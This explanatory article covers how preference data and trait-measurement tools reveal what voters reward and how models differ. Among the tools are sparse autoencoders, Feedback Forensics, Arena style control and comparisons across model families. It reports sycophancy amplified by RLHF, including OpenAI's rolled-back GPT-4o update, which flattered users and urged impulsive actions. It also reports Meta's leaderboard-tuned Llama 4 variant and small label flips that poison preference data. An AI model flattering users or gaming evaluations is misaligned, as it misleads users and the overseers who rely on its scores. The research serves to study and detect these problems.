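Movva and colleagues convert both responses in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. The result is a list of numbers that represents how the responses differ in meaning, but people can't interpret the individual numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct such a list from a set of features, with only a few active at a time. This limit tends to make each feature capture one recurring pattern, such as one response using emojis when the other does not. Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder on each dataset, with 32 features, of which about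 four are active for any pair.

A language model, GPT-5, then reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the difference. To check the description, a smaller model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature unless those labels correlate significantly with the feature's activity. The researchers use the votes only in the final step, when a statistical model estimates how each feature relates to them, holding the difference in length constant.

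This order lets Movva and colleagues separate measurable preferences, the ways in which the paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict votes. Any trait list, fixed or discovered, is limited by what the responses contain. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the votes can't show whether people like formality. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. Yet PRISM's features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's mostly concern content, such as whether a response discusses social justice. This is probably because PRISM's responses came from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment's came from a single model asked for four answers reflecting diverse values.

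Predictions from the features had an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets. AUC measures how well a predictor ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A reward model, a language model trained to predict preferences without explaining them, reached 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features capture, on average, 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of what the full embeddings can predict. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so these figures describe subjective conversations.

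Some participants in Community Alignment wrote explanations of why they chose a response, which the method did not use. A judge model matched the explanation to at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases. The rate was still 33.3% with four randomly chosen inactive features, which suggests that either the feature descriptions or the judge's matching criteria were fairly loose.

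The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Movva and colleagues changed the training votes. On Arena, the feature with the largest effect on votes was refusal, which lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other scores did not drop significantly, so the votes found using this feature had trained the reward model to prefer unsafe answers.

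Movva and colleagues also report that WIMHF found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI, which missed Arena voters' dislike of refusals. ICAI's 10% filter is one possible reason, since only 8.8% of the Arena pairs in their study contained an explicit refusal. The curated list includes refusals, so a fixed list would have been enough to detect this preference.

Researchers still need to check a feature's description against the pairs. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so it would probably be wrong to conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism.

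Other researchers use sparse autoencoders inside a model instead of on embeddings of responses. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* trains them on the internal activity of a seven-billion-parameter preference model to find the features that push its reward up or down. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe the features, one of which responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. This can show what a reward model has learned to score highly, which may differ from what the original voters wanted.

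### Three tools on the same data

Findeis and colleagues ran Feedback Forensics, ICAI and VibeCheck on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref to compare the traits that experts and non-experts favoured. All three used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Feedback Forensics used its curated list and needed only one set of trait labels, while the discovery tools, ICAI and VibeCheck, had to run separately for each group of annotators.

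Neither discovery tool returned an identical trait name for both groups. VibeCheck proposed "Depth of Content" for the experts and "Content Depth" for the non-experts. ICAI proposed "provides more detailed explanations" for one group and "provides more detailed information" for the other. The two groups probably wanted similar things here, but a person would have to decide which names mean the same thing. Even then, VibeCheck's coefficients would not be comparable, because it puts those from each run on a separate scale. With the fixed list, the groups could be compared directly. Verbosity had a strength of 0.23 for experts and 0.35 for non-experts.

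Automatic discovery produced some candidates to add to the list: level of detail from ICAI, and completeness and technical complexity from VibeCheck. Verbosity does not cover these, because a long answer can be vague and a short one highly technical. ICAI also found close equivalents of several traits already on the list, including conciseness, formality and empathy, which is some evidence that the list covers common differences.

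The team then switched off VibeCheck's discovery and gave it the ten traits that Feedback Forensics had scored as strongest for the experts. The two tools' scores had the same sign for eight of the ten. Politeness scored 0.12 with both tools, and "provides more examples" scored 0.18 with Feedback Forensics and 0.22 with VibeCheck. The exceptions were verbosity and conciseness, which had the two largest scores in Feedback Forensics (0.23 and −0.25) but were within about 0.01 of zero in VibeCheck. Since these traits are near opposites, this may be a single disagreement. Both tools used the same judge model, so how a tool prompts the judge can change the scores even when the traits are identical.

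This comparison is limited evidence of which tool is better, because the makers of one tool ran it on a small sample and gave VibeCheck one round of discovery instead of the three its designers normally use. But the unstable names are a more general problem, since Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs can produce different vibes.

### The goblin problem

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward in training. The habit is a difficult case for trait profiles because it was distinctive and eventually conspicuous, but few people would have thought to put it on a list of traits to test.

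After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included. It had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" had become 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

After a larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which told the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so on average a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

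The team next compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The outputs came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a reward score makes some kinds of output more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words. Mentions also rose at almost the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions, so the pattern had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. Some of the model's outputs had become training data for later models, which could reinforce the pattern.

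The curated list would probably have missed this, because none of its 40 entries mentions creatures, metaphors or repeated words. Scores for humour, originality or casual language might have risen, but a playful personality is supposed to produce these traits, so the increase would have looked like success. Findeis and colleagues cite the goblins as a reason for better measurement tools, yet they also describe characteristic words and phrases as less related to personality.

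Adding "mentions goblins" to the list would not have been enough either. OpenAI gives relative increases, not the underlying rate, but if one response in 1,000 mentioned a goblin, the toolkit's usual 500 prompts would yield 0.5 such responses on average. Even in a much larger sample, the trait's strength could hardly exceed 0.001, because strength cannot exceed relevance.

The discovery tools can also miss rare habits. ICAI might propose a principle about goblins after reading a pair that contained one, but its default filter would remove any principle relevant to less than 10% of pairs. VibeCheck samples 20 examples per round and requires a separability of at least 0.05, which a trait cannot reach if it separates fewer than 5% of pairs. WIMHF has no such cut-off, but it uses only 32 features for a whole dataset, so one of them is unlikely to represent a habit this rare.

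Discovery would have a better chance if it compared each new model with its predecessor on a very large number of responses, and counted words as well as asking a judge about traits. Counting takes so little compute that it could cover every word in the vocabulary, although so many tests require a strict correction for chance findings. The search would also need to examine each setting separately. If the average rate of goblin mentions were the invented one in 1,000, Nerdy responses would mention goblins about 27 times as often, or in roughly 13 of 500 responses. A careful reader could notice that many, but they would still be too few to pass the default filters of ICAI or VibeCheck.

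Word counts would still need interpretation. OpenAI later found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Someone has to recognise that the first four words belong together, and a judge model may be able to help once it has the list of unusually common words.

OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had begun training. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but employees noticed the goblins again when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

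## Traits that human voters favour

A trait counts as encouraged if, in more than half of the pairs, voters choose the response labelled as showing it, and as discouraged if they do so in fewer than half. Pairs are included only when both the vote and the label pick a response. This is only a correlation, so voters may not have noticed the trait, let alone wanted it. Findeis and colleagues applied the test to Arena, MultiPref and PRISM.

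### What Arena voters reward

Arena voters most strongly encourage structured formatting (a strength of 0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Factual correctness follows at 0.11, then examples and confident statements at 0.10 each. Voters most strongly discourage conciseness (−0.09). They also tend to reject responses that have an avoidant tone (−0.07), acknowledge limitations or uncertainty (−0.05), or refuse to answer (−0.05).

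Arena voters seem to favour factual correctness more than structure or verbosity, even though it ranks lower. When the judge labelled one response more factually correct, voters chose it about two-thirds of the time (a kappa of 0.35). They chose the more structured response 62% of the time and the more verbose one 58% of the time. Correctness has a lower strength because the judge found a difference in only 30% of pairs, compared with 71% for structure and 96% for verbosity. The judge sees only the two responses, though, so its label may partly reflect which one looks more correct.

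### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

Findeis and colleagues divided MultiPref's human verdicts into two expert and two non-expert sets and compared them with GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the same pairs. The table shows the five traits whose strengths differ most between annotators.

| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
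| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts chose the more verbose response about 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4-Turbo 70%. The gap between experts and non-experts is small but probably real, because the two sets from the same kind of annotator never differ by more than 0.02.

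Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and GPT-4-Turbo even more so, may follow simpler rules that the measured traits capture well. Experts may weigh things that are not on the list of traits, such as whether a method suits the problem. But less consistent voting would also pull the experts' strengths towards zero, and the trait scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. One check would be to compare how often two experts agree with each other and how often two non-experts do.

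### Politeness and formality on PRISM

PRISM's participants favoured longer answers too (0.26), even though Kirk and colleagues had told every model to stay within 50 words. Their next strongest preferences were for formal language (0.17) and politeness (0.15), and Arena voters were almost indifferent to both on average. The MultiPref column below combines the experts and non-experts.

| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
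|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| More formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| More casual language | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

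When one response was more polite, PRISM's participants chose it 63% of the time and MultiPref's annotators about 70%, while Arena's voters split evenly. The difference in politeness between the datasets is therefore not only due to how often the trait came up.

The prompts could explain PRISM's results, since a formal and polite reply may suit a conversation about religion better than a request to fix code. The voters could also explain them, because PRISM used paid, international participants and Arena uses volunteers. An analyst could test the first explanation by comparing the same people's ratings in PRISM's unguided conversations with their ratings in conversations about values or controversial topics. If the preference for politeness disappeared in the unguided conversations, the prompts would be the more likely cause.

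### Rare traits that reverse

The datasets differ most sharply on traits that rarely distinguish the responses. Most of these traits have strengths close to zero in every dataset, so the following table gives kappas instead.

| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More offensive | 0.74 | −0.70 | −0.43 |
| Includes inappropriate language | 0.70 | −0.75 | −0.47 |
| Suggests illegal activities | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
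| Agrees with user even if factually incorrect | 0.29 | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Contains less harmful information | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.75 | 0.18 | −0.33 |

As with offensive responses, Arena voters chose the less restrained response in the other rows, while MultiPref's annotators chose the more restrained one. The six rows are not independent findings, because a single pair can count towards several of them. For example, a crude joke may be both offensive and inappropriate, and the response it beat may have been a refusal.

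Arena voters write their own prompts. Someone who asks for a rude joke will probably be annoyed by a refusal and vote for the model that told the joke. A MultiPref annotator judging the same exchange didn't ask for the joke and may go by what a chatbot ought to say. Some of MultiPref's prompts also come from Anthropic's data on harmless answers, which include deliberate attempts to provoke harmful responses, and a refusal is often the better answer to those. Researchers could separate the effects of prompts and voters by asking MultiPref's annotators to judge the Arena pairs.

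### Agreement with a trait and the wish for it

Arena's verbosity score could reflect a preference for something that long answers tend to have, not for length itself. Findeis published a heatmap of the agreement between trait labels on Arena, which shows how many other traits could explain the score. Each kappa value in the heatmap measures agreement only on the pairs where both labels pick a response.

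| | Structure | Verbosity | Correctness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.60 | | | |
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.30 | | |
| Examples | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.46 | |
| Confidence | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Arena's five most encouraged traits all tend to appear together. When both labels distinguish the two responses in a pair, the more structured response is also the more verbose one about 80% of the time, and the more confident response is also labelled more correct about 80% of the time. Verbosity and conciseness have a kappa of −0.99, so the judge almost never gives both labels to the same response.

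Arena's verbosity score could be about the same even if voters cared nothing about length itself. Suppose structure influenced votes, but length and everything else related to it did not. The kappa between votes and verbosity would then be roughly the kappa between votes and structure (0.24) times the kappa between structure and verbosity (0.60), or 0.14. The measured value is 0.16.

If voters instead responded only to length, the kappa for structure would be 0.16 × 0.60, or 0.10, well below the measured 0.24, so length alone doesn't explain the preference for formatting. Confidence and correctness show a similar asymmetry. A preference for correctness alone would give confidence a kappa of 0.35 × 0.59, or 0.21, close to the measured 0.23, while a preference for confidence alone would give correctness a kappa of only 0.14, compared with the measured 0.35. These products are approximate because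 the kappas come from different subsets of pairs, and they don't rule out that voters liked both traits.

The same problem affects one of Arena's more worrying results, that voters disfavour responses that acknowledge limitations or uncertainty. The judge's labels for this trait and for refusals have a kappa of 0.80, and both apply in about 5% of all pairs. If votes in those pairs depended only on the refusal, they would match the uncertainty labels with a kappa of about −0.75 × 0.80, or −0.60. Multiplying by 5% gives −0.03 of the trait's total strength of −0.05, so more than half of the apparent dislike of acknowledged uncertainty could be dislike of refusals. An analyst could check this by removing every pair with a refusal and recomputing the score.

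### Style control and sentiment control

Arena's operators face a version of this problem with their leaderboard. If voters like long answers, a model can climb the ranking by writing more. Style control, which the site introduced in 2024, adds the length and formatting of the responses to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

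Each *z* is the difference between the two responses on one feature, such as length, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The γs are estimated together with the models' coefficients. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduces sentiment control, which adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from "Very Negative" to "Very Positive", to the features.

Recall the invented models X and Y, where X won 40 of 60 votes. Suppose the votes divide as follows.

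| Longer response | Pairs | Votes for X | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's | 45 | 35 | 78% |
| Y's | 15 | 5 | 33% |

Without style control, the gap between the models' coefficients is 0.69, which gives X a 67% chance of winning. Style control here adds a variable *z*, which is 1 when X's response is longer and −1 when Y's is. The best fit then has a length effect of 0.97 and a gap of only 0.28 between the models, so most of X's lead is associated with its longer answers. With answers of equal length, X would have a 57% chance of beating Y.

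This estimate is possible because Y sometimes wrote the longer response. If X's response had been longer in all 60 pairs, we couldn't tell from the votes whether people preferred X or length, since any split of the 0.69 between the two would fit equally well. On the real leaderboard, votes on other models help to estimate the length effect. But that requires the effect to be the same for every model and prompt, and people probably want more length in a tutorial than in a limerick.

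Even a precise estimate of γ is not enough to tell why voters liked longer answers. If they wanted complete answers, which are usually longer, γ will be positive and the adjustment will remove some of a model's credit for completeness. Arena acknowledges that its sentiment analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers. The adjustment also covers only the features in the equation, so if confident phrasing wins votes regardless of length, formatting and sentiment, its effect remains in the models' coefficients.

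Researchers can separate these influences better by rewriting a response to change one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such pairs to compare people's preferences with those of preference models, which are trained to predict human choices. Features such as flattery had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the models' preferences. Across the biases in the study, the models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of evaluations. A feature can therefore correlate with winning in ordinary preference data even if people slightly dislike it when it is the main difference between two responses.

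### From votes to a trained model

The trained models in that study gave higher scores to responses with features that people did not favour. Many developers use such a model as a reward model, which means they train a chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly. The chatbot's traits also depend on its existing tendencies and the developer's other choices, so they may differ from the traits the voters encouraged.

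Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The direction of the change depends on how the reward varies with agreement across the responses that the model already gives. In the simplest case, a share *p* of those responses agree with a user's mistaken belief, and training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here *r* is the reward and β is the strength of training. At the start, *p* changes at the rate

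$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} = p(1 - p)\,(\bar{r}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{r}_{\text{other}})$$

where the two averages are the mean rewards of responses that agree and those that do not. Suppose a model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for every response that agrees and 0.5 for every other response. With β = 1, the share rises to 29%, and with β = 4 it reaches 65%. A modest gap in reward can produce a large change in behaviour if training is strong enough.

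This process cannot amplify a trait that the model never shows, because *p* = 0. The gap in average reward for a trait can also come from other traits that occur with it. If the reward model rewards only structure, but the chatbot's structured answers also tend to be longer, training will initially favour longer answers too. The overlap between traits that makes it hard to tell what voters wanted can therefore also affect what a model learns, if the same traits occur together in the chatbot's own responses.

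Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the penalty that stops sycophancy from rising while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

### How far preference data favour sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an early study from 2023 by Sharma and colleagues. They labelled the features of responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and used regression to estimate which features predicted people's choices. People tended to prefer responses that matched their own beliefs.

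The 2026 paper revisits the question with a grader that also accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. On Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A measure of agreement that ignores the facts would wrongly count a voter's preference for agreeing with a correct user as rewarding sycophancy.

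The trait labels from Findeis and colleagues suggest similar variation. The label for agreeing with the user "even if factually incorrect" applied to 5% of Arena pairs, and voters chose the agreeing response in about 65% of them. MultiPref's annotators chose it 32% of the time. A developer who trained on Arena votes would have more reason to worry about sycophancy than one who trained on MultiPref.

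A model can also learn sycophancy before it is trained on preference data. Developers usually first train it to imitate example answers, and it can pick up flattery from those. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy in the data from both stages.

### Experiments on trained models

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what training on preferences changes inside a model. They left two of Google's Gemma 2 models unaltered and trained a small add-on to turn up or down internal features identified by a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on a version of the UltraFeedback dataset labelled by a reward model rather than people. They then used an automated classifier to sort the features into groups, including style (such as list formatting and punctuation) and alignment (such as honesty and safety).

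In the larger, nine-billion-parameter model, the add-on raised the share of active features related to style by 256% and cut the share related to alignment by 54%. The researchers switched off its adjustments to one group at a time to find out which changes mattered. The loss on the preference data, where lower is better, rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style adjustments and to 2.67 without the alignment adjustments. The difference was greater in the two-billion-parameter model, where the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style adjustments and only to 2.63 without the alignment adjustments.

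These results show that style was a large part of what this add-on learned from these preferences, but not that ordinary training makes models less honest. The larger model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rose from 61.0 to 62.1. With the add-on, its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 75.7 to 0, which a developer would not accept in a finished chatbot.

Changing the labels while keeping the responses the same tests the effect of votes more directly. Movva and colleagues did this by reversing Arena votes on refusals, and this changed which responses the reward model scored higher. To establish the effect on a chatbot, researchers would also have to train one chatbot against the original reward model and another against the altered one, then compare their responses.

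*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) suggests how few labels such an experiment might need to change. Its researchers took 20% of a set of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and made the longer response the winner in each. This meant flipping only 6.56% of the labels in the full set, because the longer response had already won about two-thirds of the comparisons in that sample. In a separate set of 15,000 comparisons, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to score sycophancy, then flipped labels where the winner was slightly less sycophantic than the loser. This changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 600, which would be hard to spot by reading the dataset.

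Developers can also counteract a preference they know about. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, biases towards verbosity and formatting are easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy. GPT-5.1-Chat, for instance, is far less verbose than GPT-4o (strength −0.85), although voters in all three datasets favoured longer answers.

### The GPT-4o rollback

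The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in training is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

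This account is consistent with a model learning a trait because users reward it, but it does not show how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. The ratings were also not pairwise preference data, since a thumbs-up applies to a single response. A clean test would have trained the same model with and without the ratings.

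Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy, its other offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result was weak reassurance, because if people tend to reward agreeable answers, a test of what they like will favour the same trait as the training signal. OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that it would let concerns about personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. In its first statement on the rollback, it also said that it would change how it used feedback, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

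## Traits that distinguish one model from another

Preference data show which traits voters favour, but a developer also needs to know which traits a finished model has. A model exhibits a trait if its responses show more of that trait than other models' responses to the same prompts. A developer can measure this by pairing each of the target model's responses with one from a single reference model and having a judge decide which response, if either, shows more of the trait. The trait's strength is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target model's response minus the share in which it picks the reference model's.

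Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.34 for bold and italic text against GPT-4o. It would get this score if it used more of it in 67% of pairs and less in 33%, or if it used more in 34% and the judge saw no difference in the rest. The score also ignores the size of each difference, so one extra bold word counts as much as fifty.

### Ten models against GPT-4o

Findeis and colleagues compared ten models from three families with GPT-4o, giving each model the same 500 English prompts from Arena. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic update that OpenAI rolled back. The table shows four of the 40 traits.

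| Model | Bold and italic text | More verbose | Compliments the user's question | Ethical considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
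| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | −0.58 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The families diverged in their use of bold and italic text, with the newest models ranging from −0.43 (GPT-5.3-Chat) to 0.68 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users' questions far more than GPT-4o did, but the families have since converged, and the newest model in each is within 0.03 of GPT-4o on this trait.

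Ethical considerations varied little across the ten models, though this may have more to do with the prompts than with the models. In the Arena votes, the judge found a difference on this trait in only 19% of pairs, compared with 48% in PRISM, where participants discussed values and controversial subjects. The same models might differ more on PRISM's prompts.

Findeis and colleagues measured how much each model family changed by taking the difference between its highest and lowest score on each trait, then averaging these ranges over all 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. They left GPT-4o out of the ChatGPT figure because it is older than every other model in the comparison. ChatGPT's larger range is more striking because its three remaining models were released closer together than the models in either of the other families.

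Bold text, verbosity, structured formatting and conciseness account for about 40% of ChatGPT's average, with each trait's range between 0.96 and 1.19. These traits are related, so a model that starts to write short, plain answers will change on all four at once. Without them, the averages calculated from the published figures are about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, so ChatGPT still changed most.

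Chance also contributes to these averages, because the highest and lowest noisy scores will differ even if the models are identical. Many of the scores have a 95% interval of about ±0.05. If their errors were independent, the highest and lowest scores of three or four identical models would typically differ by 0.04 to 0.05 on such a trait.

Model families also changed at different times and in different ways, which an average range doesn't show. Most of ChatGPT's change came between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, when its answers became much shorter and plainer. Between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, Gemini kept its heavy formatting, but its score for friendliness fell from 0.48 to −0.10 and its score for enthusiasm from 0.36 to 0.01. Claude moved more gradually towards bold text and structure. These shifts also appear with a second judge from another company, although its scores for some other traits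 are quite different.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weights model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of the model. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

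The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that several testers found Maverick performed very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says testers then noticed that Meta had entered a model optimised for conversation, which was different from the one people could download. LMArena later added the public version to its ranking. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post from 11 April that puts it in 32nd place.

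By the time Findeis and colleagues studied the case, they could not prompt the experimental version, but the Arena team had published a set of its responses with the prompts. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had the judge compare each new response with the stored one. A conventional benchmark uses its own prompts, so it would have required access to the experimental model. The labels that rdnfn released include a separate file for this comparison.

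| Trait | Strength of the experimental version against the public one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| More actively engages with the user | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.92 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

Most of these scores are extreme. A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version gave the more verbose response in at least 97% of pairs. For compliments, the figure is at least 92%. Although the table compares two versions of Maverick, six of its scores are larger in magnitude than any in the ten-model comparison, which includes models from three companies. The largest score there is −0.85, for GPT-5.1-Chat's verbosity.

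Comparing the two versions directly was the right choice, because people wanted to know how the model they could download differed from the one on the leaderboard. The scores don't show whether the public version was unusually dull or the experimental one unusually effusive. Finding out would require comparing both with other models.

The experimental version may have ranked higher because of its manner, and the votes from summer 2024 offer some support for this. When two responses differed in enthusiasm, Arena voters chose the more enthusiastic one about 58% of the time, the same rate as for verbosity. Enthusiasm had a low strength in those votes (0.03) mainly because responses differed in enthusiasm in only 18% of pairs, but the experimental Maverick was so enthusiastic that its responses would probably have differed from its opponents' in most battles. Still, enthusiastic answers may also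 have been longer or better, and the two versions may have differed in ability. To find out how much manner contributed, researchers could rewrite the experimental version's responses in the public version's style and ask people to vote on both.

### Two ways a reference model can mislead

If two models begin every answer by calling the user's question brilliant, their strength against each other is about zero, the same as for two models that never flatter anyone. When the judge labels both responses as complimentary, the pair counts for neither model. If the judge instead picks one because of some trivial difference, each model should win about half the pairs.

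The convergence on compliments therefore doesn't show that the newest models have stopped complimenting users. They may all do so as often as GPT-4o did. Counting the judge's "both" and "none" answers in the published labels would give a rough idea of how common compliments were.

One advantage of a fixed reference is that it can reveal changes shared by all new models. If every company made its models more flattering from 2025 onwards, the new models would all score higher for flattery than the reference, GPT-4o from November 2024. That trend could disappear from the scores if researchers replaced the reference each year with a current model.

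Changing the reference model can also reverse an apparent trait. Claude Opus 4.7 uses more bold text than GPT-4o (0.34), and Gemini 2.5 Pro does so more consistently (0.71). If Gemini 2.5 Pro were the reference, GPT-4o would score −0.71, because swapping the two models only reverses the sign. Opus 4.7 might well score negative too, and would then appear to use bold text sparingly.

This last step is an inference, since Findeis and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strength for that comparison can't be found by subtracting one score from the other (0.34 − 0.71 = −0.37). For example, suppose that GPT-4o used exactly two bold phrases in each of 200 responses. The table gives two invented sets of counts for the other models.

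| | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opus 4.7 against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3 phrases in 134 responses, 1 in 66 | 5 phrases in 171 responses, 0 in 29 | −0.71 |
| Case 2 | 10 phrases in 134 responses, 0 in 66 | 3 phrases in 171 responses, 1 in 29 | 0.34 |

In both cases, Opus 4.7 scores (134 − 66)/200 = 0.34 against GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores (171 − 29)/200 = 0.71. In case 1, Opus 4.7 has more bold text than Gemini 2.5 Pro only in the 29 responses where Gemini used none. In case 2, it has more in 134 responses, because it uses a lot of bold text whenever it uses any. The direct comparison between Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore has opposite signs in the two cases, even though each model's score against GPT-4o is the same in both.

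Case 2 is probably less realistic, since it requires Opus 4.7 to alternate between extremes, but the published strengths can't rule it out. Findeis and colleagues have released the models' responses, so anyone can pair Opus 4.7's with Gemini 2.5 Pro's and measure the difference directly.

### Absolute scales, more references and anchor texts

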